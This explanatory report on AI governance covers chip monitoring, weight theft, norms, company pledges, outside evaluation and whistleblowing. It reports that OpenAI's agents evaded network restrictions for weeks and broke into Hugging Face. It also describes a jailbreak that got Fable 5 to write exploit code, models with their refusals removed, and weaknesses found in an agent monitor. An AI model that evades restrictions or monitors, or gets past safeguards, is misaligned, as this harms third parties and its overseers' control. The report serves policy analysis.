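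Power data are more useful alongside import records. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres will have to disclose their electricity use and the AI chips they import. If a company has imported 10,000 chips but uses enough power for only 1,000, an inspector has a good reason to visit, though some companies may have a legitimate stock of unused chips. Honest companies should already know both figures, so reporting them would cost little extra.

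### Websites that host models

A company that hosts models, such as Hugging Face, can see a model's files, description, uploading account and number of downloads. It can remove the model, tell the original developer or report the uploader to the police. Some uploaders advertise that they have removed a model's refusals, which makes these models easy to identify.

However, the description may be false, and a model's weights do not reveal its purpose. A host could test models by asking them dangerous questions. Hugging Face offers more than two million models, so it could start with the most downloaded ones. But removing every model that does not refuse such questions would harm many lawful users.

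Removal also doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded, which they can share elsewhere. Hosts are more likely to help stop someone who sells a complete criminal service, because the seller has to advertise it and keep it online.

### Protecting weights from theft

Anyone who steals a private model's weights gets a copy that its developer can't monitor. In 2024 the research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which set out five security levels. Each level describes the attackers that a developer's defences should usually be able to stop.

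| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person for several days; $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks; $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten people for several months; $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hackers on a routine operation | A hundred people for a year; $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, treating the theft as a top priority | A thousand people for years; $1 billion |

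RAND thought that developers would need years of work and government help to reach level 5.

Companies have made more modest claims. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had strengthened its defences against most criminal groups, but it did not claim to stop the most sophisticated state hackers. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended security at about level 2 for models that could greatly help hackers, and level 4 for models that could automate AI research. Outsiders can do little to check whether either company meets its target.

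One of Anthropic's measures was to limit how quickly data can leave the computers that hold the weights. If only one gigabyte a day could leave unnoticed, a thief would need 140 days to take a 140-gigabyte model, which gives security staff more chances to catch him. However, employees have to wait longer to move large files and must explain unusual transfers.

Such limits help only if staff act on the alarms. OpenAI's agents had been getting around its network restrictions for weeks before they broke into Hugging Face, and a human thief might have had as much time.

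Prosecutors can more easily reach an insider than a foreign hacker, because the company knows his name and he often lives nearby. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied thousands of pages about its AI supercomputing systems while planning a Chinese start-up. According to prosecutors, he uploaded files to a personal account for about a year, and a colleague scanned his badge so he would appear to be at the office when he was in China. He took designs and other documents, but not a model's weights.

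In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets (Justice Department, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). The trade-secret convictions stood, but the judge later set aside the espionage convictions because he found insufficient evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (Business Today, 2026).

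On 1 September Ding received one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release (Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He must also pay almost $190,000 in restitution. Each trade-secret count carried a maximum of ten years in prison. The case shows the law can punish this kind of theft without proof of a link to a government, but the sentence is unlikely to deter someone who hopes to found a billion-dollar company.

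### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government acted against the supplier of a model whose safeguards someone had bypassed, rather than looking for an offender.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Officials learned of the researchers' report and applied export controls to both models on 12 June.

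The order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company could not reliably check nationality straight away, so it cut off everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), warned other developers that they might need to be able to check their users' nationality.

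According to Myle, in *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks*, Anthropic initially said that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new models. After examining the report, the company said that less capable models could find the same flaws. All eight other models it tested could reproduce the attack code, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, which an American order to Anthropic does not affect.

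The company nevertheless trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to powerful models for testing, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 came back only for a set of US organisations.

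Nobody outside the negotiations knows which of these changes persuaded the department. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* attributed the decision to the security commitments. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to address the government's concerns, particularly about foreign users. According to Anthropic, government testers agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong.

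Acting against the supplier was quick. Anthropic repaired the weakness for all the model's users within 18 days, whereas Hsu's smuggling scheme had lasted about seven months when agents arrested him. Officials could get the repair without identifying an attacker or finding a country willing to extradite one, and a repaired filter works against offenders wherever they live.

But the order stopped far more lawful use than crime. The known bypass came from researchers who reported it, so there was no offender to pursue. If Anthropic's tests were accurate, a criminal could get the same help from another model, while companies that used Fable 5 for defense lost access to it. A short deadline for repairing the filter would probably have achieved as much while disrupting less lawful use.

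The episode also gives developers a reason to discourage outside testing, because one report can take a product off the market.

A shared way of judging jailbreaks could make such decisions more proportionate. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use in an attack, and how easy it is to discover. The Amazon bypass would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right.

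Anthropic's draft bill would make it much harder to suspend a model. A federal judge would have to find an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* in The News International. That standard would have ruled out the June order, but it might also prevent the government from acting on a serious weakness until someone was about to exploit it. Anthropic also has an interest in a high threshold because it would be subject to the rule.

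Pressure on a supplier works best when criminals cannot get the same thing elsewhere, which may be true of the newest hosted models for a few months after release. Such pressure is a poor substitute for pursuing someone who is already attacking people, because that person can switch suppliers.

### Where detection fails

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, a model that takes a thousand chips six months to train today would take about 44 chips six months to train in three years. Those chips would use roughly 60 kilowatts, which might be less than a small office building uses.

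Governments could lower their thresholds in response, but they would then have to monitor many more people. A threshold low enough to catch 44 chips would also cover universities, hospitals and small businesses.

Altering an existing model already takes too little computing power to detect this way. The billion-token retraining run described earlier would take eight rented chips about a day and a half and cost less than $600. Thousands of customers place similar orders for lawful work. Someone who downloads a copy that another person has altered does not need to retrain anything.

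New sales rules cannot affect chips already in circulation. If all 115,000 smuggled chips were in one well-connected data centre, they could perform 10²⁵ operations in about two and a half days. They are probably scattered, and some will fail each year, but the rest will keep working without further contact with the companies that made or sold them.

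## Norms among researchers, companies and hackers

A cloud provider has little reason to notice a team that rents eight chips to retrain a model. But the team's members know what they are using the chips for, and their friends may too. Norms can therefore influence conduct that police and gatekeepers never see.

### How a norm changes what people do

Some people obey a norm because breaking it would trouble their conscience. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned in 2024 and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their concern about safety who had recently left the company. A resignation may warn the public, but it also leaves fewer employees who would object if the company neglected safety again.

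Some companies follow norms because they care about their reputation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) graded AI companies on safety and failed xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. A failing grade may worry a company that sells to hospitals or banks, but it matters little to one whose customers want cheap models with few refusals.

Peers can refuse to employ, fund or publish someone. They need much less proof than a court does, so these penalties are quick and sometimes unjust. Colleagues can also report what they have seen to the employer, the police or a journalist.

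Becker's formula for deterrence can include these pressures. Let g be the guilt a person would feel, q the chance that peers find out, and r what their rejection would cost him. With b, p and s as before, he offends if:

b > g + q × r + p × s

Suppose an AI researcher could make $50,000 by selling an altered model to fraudsters. As with the thief in the earlier example, the expected cost of legal punishment is only $3,000. But if there is a 10% chance that colleagues find out, and losing his career would cost him $1 million, their reaction adds an expected cost of $100,000. He therefore has good reason to refuse even if he feels no guilt. For a professional criminal with no such career to lose, r may be close to zero.

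### How a law can strengthen or weaken a norm

In *On the Expressive Function of Law* (1996), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that laws influence people partly by stating what is acceptable. Many cities require owners to clean up after their dogs, and most owners comply even though the cities rarely fine anyone. With the law in place, neighbours can complain more easily, and owners are less likely to feel wronged when they do.

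In *The Expressive Powers of Law* (2015), Richard McAdams describes two ways a law can influence behaviour without punishment. It can coordinate people who want to avoid a collision, as a give-way sign does for drivers. It can also inform people, because a ban suggests that legislators have found a danger or that most people disapprove.

There is some evidence for this effect. A few Swiss cantons used to fine people roughly a dollar for not voting, and the economist Patricia Funk found in 2007 that turnout fell when cantons abolished the fine. Few people would vote just to avoid a one-dollar fine, so the law seems to have worked mainly by signaling that voting was a duty.

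Penalties can also undermine a norm. In an experiment by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, some day-care centres in Haifa started fining parents who collected their children late. Lateness roughly doubled, apparently because parents began to treat the fine as a price, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. A small fine for skipping a safety test could have the same effect on an AI company.

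A law that people consider unjust may weaken their respect for other laws. In experiments by the legal scholar Janice Nadler, people who had read about unjust laws said they were more willing to break unrelated ones. Many programmers consider the CFAA unjust because of Aaron Swartz, an activist who faced decades in prison for downloading academic articles and died by suicide in 2013 before his trial. An offence limited to supplying altered models to criminals would state a rule most researchers already accept. A law against every jailbreak would criminalise people who report weaknesses, and could make them less willing to respect the narrower rule too.

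### The gene-edited babies

In November 2018, He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He wanted to make them resistant to HIV, although doctors already had safer ways to prevent the infection. Scientists almost everywhere thought such experiments were premature.

More than 100 Chinese scientists condemned He Jiankui's creation of gene-edited twins within about a day of the news. His university dismissed him in January 2019, and no scientific journal has published his account of the twins. The legal response was slower. Chinese guidelines prohibited what he had done but carried no criminal penalty, so prosecutors charged him with practising medicine illegally. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan. Since March 2021, Chinese criminal law has specifically forbidden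 implanting edited human embryos, with a maximum sentence of seven years in prison.

The condemnation made the norm clearer, and the new offence added a penalty for breaking it. When the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he planned to implant edited embryos, other scientists objected and Russia's health ministry called the plan premature. Rebrikov is not known to have gone ahead. He Jiankui left prison in 2022, opened another laboratory and soon proposed research on editing embryos against Alzheimer's disease. Private investors have since funded American companies that hope to make embryo editing safe enough to use. Peers and courts seem to have stopped further births from edited embryos, at least any that are known, but some scientists and investors still want to pursue the technology.

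The norm failed before the announcement. Several foreign scientists knew of He's plans and none spoke out publicly, though some say they urged him not to go ahead. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised He's company, learned of the pregnancy by email and replied that he disapproved and would rather not be kept informed. The scientists had no obvious office to report it to, and a scientist told something in confidence may feel that keeping quiet is also a duty.

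### The ransomware ban on criminal forums

Criminals have norms too. On 7 May 2021 a ransomware gang called DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, whose pipeline carries almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut it down for several days, and drivers queued for petrol. Within about a week, two leading Russian-language crime forums, XSS and Exploit, banned ransomware advertisements, as did the English-language forum RaidForums.

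The administrators banned ransomware because the threat of punishment made them fear losing their forums. They complained that ransomware attracted too much attention, and did not claim to feel sorry for the victims. DarkSide announced that it was closing after losing control of its servers.

Gangs could no longer recruit openly on the forums, but they moved to private messages and to a new forum that welcomed them. Thieves still sold access to company networks on the old forums. By July, a gang called BlackMatter, which researchers linked to DarkSide, was advertising there to buy such access without mentioning ransomware.

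XSS enforced its rule against cheating other criminals more firmly than its ban on ransomware. In January 2024, nearly three years after the ban, it expelled LockBit's spokesman for refusing to pay someone who had supplied access to a victim. Unlike extorting strangers, cheating other criminals threatened the forum's own trade.

A forum's rules can reduce crime when offenders depend on the forum. After a hacking forum closed its booter market in 2016, attacks stayed down for longer than after any of the police operations Collier and colleagues measured. Many booter customers were inexperienced, whereas ransomware gangs depended less on forums because they already had contacts.

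Gangs also sometimes claim to spare hospitals. After an attack on a Toronto children's hospital in December 2022, LockBit apologised, supplied a free key to unlock the files and said it had expelled the affiliate responsible. Its affiliates later attacked other hospitals.

### The disagreement over removing safeguards

Geneticists largely agreed that He Jiankui had done wrong, but people who work with AI disagree about whether it is wrong to remove a model's refusals. Many developers and safety researchers consider it irresponsible, particularly when someone publishes the altered copy, because the publisher cannot know who will download it.

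Eric Hartford, a programmer who publishes such models, made an early case for the opposite view in a blog post, *Uncensored Models* (2023). He argued that refusals mostly reflect the values of American companies, though people elsewhere have other values, and that they get in the way of lawful work, such as writing a novel about a murder. He thought a computer's owner should decide what it does, and that anyone who wants to add different safeguards needs a model without the old ones. He held users responsible for what they do with the answers.

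The argument from ownership is persuasive when a copy of the model stays on one person's computer. It is weaker when someone publishes the copy, because strangers can then use it in ways that affect other people. Holding users responsible also assumes that someone can catch them.

Milder versions of this view have spread to large companies. In October 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman defended a plan to allow erotica for adults by saying that his company was not the world's "moral police". That year Nous Research, an American developer that wants models to follow users' instructions, published a test that rewards models for answering requests that other models refuse. The test rewards refusal in three categories, including suicide and harm to children, so even people who dislike refusals seem to agree on a few limits.

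In July 2026 several AI companies signed a letter praising the tradition of building on and improving existing technology. Willison noted that Anthropic had not signed. In its own statement three days later, Anthropic warned that people could misuse models for cyber or biological attacks, but said it had never called for a ban on open-weight models. Someone can support open release without supporting copies of models that have had their refusals removed, though open release makes such copies possible.

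Websites that host AI models mostly tolerate versions with altered safeguards. *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, a 2025 study by Bahrad Sokhansanj, covered more than 8,000 repositories of such models on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's rules forbid illegal material and sexual content made without the consent of the people shown, but do not require a model to refuse anything.

Hugging Face has restricted a model when researchers objected strongly. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a model on posts from an abusive message board, then let it post thousands of messages there without telling the other users. Hundreds of researchers signed a letter condemning him, and Hugging Face disabled downloads of the model, but people had already downloaded it more than 1,000 times.

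Payment companies may have more influence than peers. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from its payment processors and new laws. Two months later, the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, so the ban had mostly changed where people could find them.

### What AI companies have promised

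In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, a kind of policy METR was promoting at the time. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, because it thought that stopping alone would help nobody. That may be true, but developers are most tempted to take risks when competitors are close, and that is when the new policy doesn't require a pause.

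Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the others do. Whether it really is one depends on how much a company would gain by racing alone. Suppose two companies value the possible outcomes like this:

| One company's choice | If the other pauses | If the other races |
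|---|---|---|
| Pause | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

This company prefers to pause as long as the other does too. If q is now the chance that the other will pause, pausing is worth 4q on average and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), so the company pauses if q is above two thirds. In this case, a public promise that outsiders can verify may be enough to get both to pause. But if racing while the other pauses were worth 5 instead of 3, the company would race even if it were certain the other would pause. The companies would then be in a prisoner's dilemma, and only a penalty or a binding agreement would help.

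Employees at AI companies have tried to show one another and their employers that many people would accept a slower pace of development. *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter published on 28 July 2026, asked the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, 1,134 people had signed by that day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The commentator thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter.

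In an earlier letter opposing some military uses of AI, Google and OpenAI employees explained why signatures matter. Pressure on each company separately "only works if none of us know where the others stand", as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. But the pacing letter did not commit anybody to slow down. Almost a quarter of the first 1,134 signers (267) were anonymous, according to a copy of the signatures by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. Some of them probably feared for their careers, even though several of their bosses had signed.

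On 12 September, after the break-in at Hugging Face, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Altman said the evaluators would have "employee-like access". This pledge is especially useful because the evaluators could check whether a company keeps its other promises.

Anthropic has largely kept its promise with one evaluator, METR. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have offices, company computers and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk staff. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic's other evaluators have much less access. Reuters had earlier reported that both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though Anthropic later became more open.

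OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. METR will examine a single large training run, a narrower task than it had proposed. The terms of most of the other agreements are public too.

| Evaluator | Task | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Assess the company's risks, with access to internal systems | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings |
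| SecureBio, at Anthropic | Review one chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Six people spend four months checking whether models secretly resist control | OpenAI can redact confidential information; remarks by staff need its confirmation or independent proof |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour | No results about models that only OpenAI uses |

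As of early December, OpenAI had kept part of its promise, but its arrangements fell well short of employee-like access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a researcher said that none of the four organisations can read the company's internal chat and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to staff. The commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen the partnerships.

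Even limited access can be useful. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had found several new weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, after testing it for three weeks. But the companies still choose their examiners. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges there is no settled way to fund such work. Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it may not want to alarm them.

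On 29 September, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It also names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. A company could therefore hire a lenient auditor and still claim to have complied.

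The Biden administration obtained similar promises from seven companies in 2023. MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024) found more testing and better labelling of AI-generated content, but no meaningful transparency or accountability. One of its reviewers, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, could not tell whether the companies would have done the same without the promises.

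Congress may make some of these promises legal requirements. A revised FRONTIER Act would expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Companies that already admit evaluators would have little to fear from these rules, which would also bind competitors that never promised anything.

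### Whether colleagues would expose a secret project

Employees often learn about a dangerous project before anyone else, but they can risk a lot by speaking up. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Kokotajlo and 12 other current or former employees of AI companies then signed the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, whereas many of the risks they worried about were not yet illegal.

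California's 2025 AI safety law protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) found that late amendments narrowed the law. Its protection for such reports covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage those risks, so it may leave out an engineer who comes across a hidden training run.

A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a company's failure to deal with a specific danger, even when no crime is involved. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Senator Chuck Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate in late September, but it was still pending in November. A ban on building certain AI would also make some dangers grounds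 for a protected report, and so protect more of the people who know about them.

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). OpenAI said all three had broken its rules on sensitive information and denied punishing anyone for raising concerns (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*).

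Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. Either way, the dismissals may discourage reporting, because employees who do not know what the three did wrong may decide it is safest not to talk to outside evaluators at all.

The more people know about a project, the more likely it is that someone will report it. If each person independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a year, a project known to 10 people has about a 10% chance of exposure that year, and one known to 300 has about a 95% chance. A company that secretly trained a very large model would need hundreds of engineers, suppliers and managers, so in a country with a free press the project would probably be exposed.

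Those chances fall sharply when a government runs the project. The main organisation behind the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme had operated for about 15 years when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989 and revealed its scale. If it employed 20,000 people on average, that was one such defection in 300,000 person-years of work. Its employees faced severe punishment for talking, and some believed the United States had a similar programme.

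Criminal groups can be less loyal. When the ransomware gang Conti declared support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, a Ukrainian with access to its systems leaked tens of thousands of its internal messages. Money can also motivate informants, and the US government has offered up to $10 million for information on the leaders of some gangs. A bill in Congress would pay people who report chip smugglers a share of the fine.

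Small groups that share a belief are the hardest to expose through informants. Three friends who alter a model at home need no outside staff, and perhaps nobody else knows what they are doing. A report is likely only if one of them has doubts, wants a reward or quarrels with the others, and knows whom to tell.
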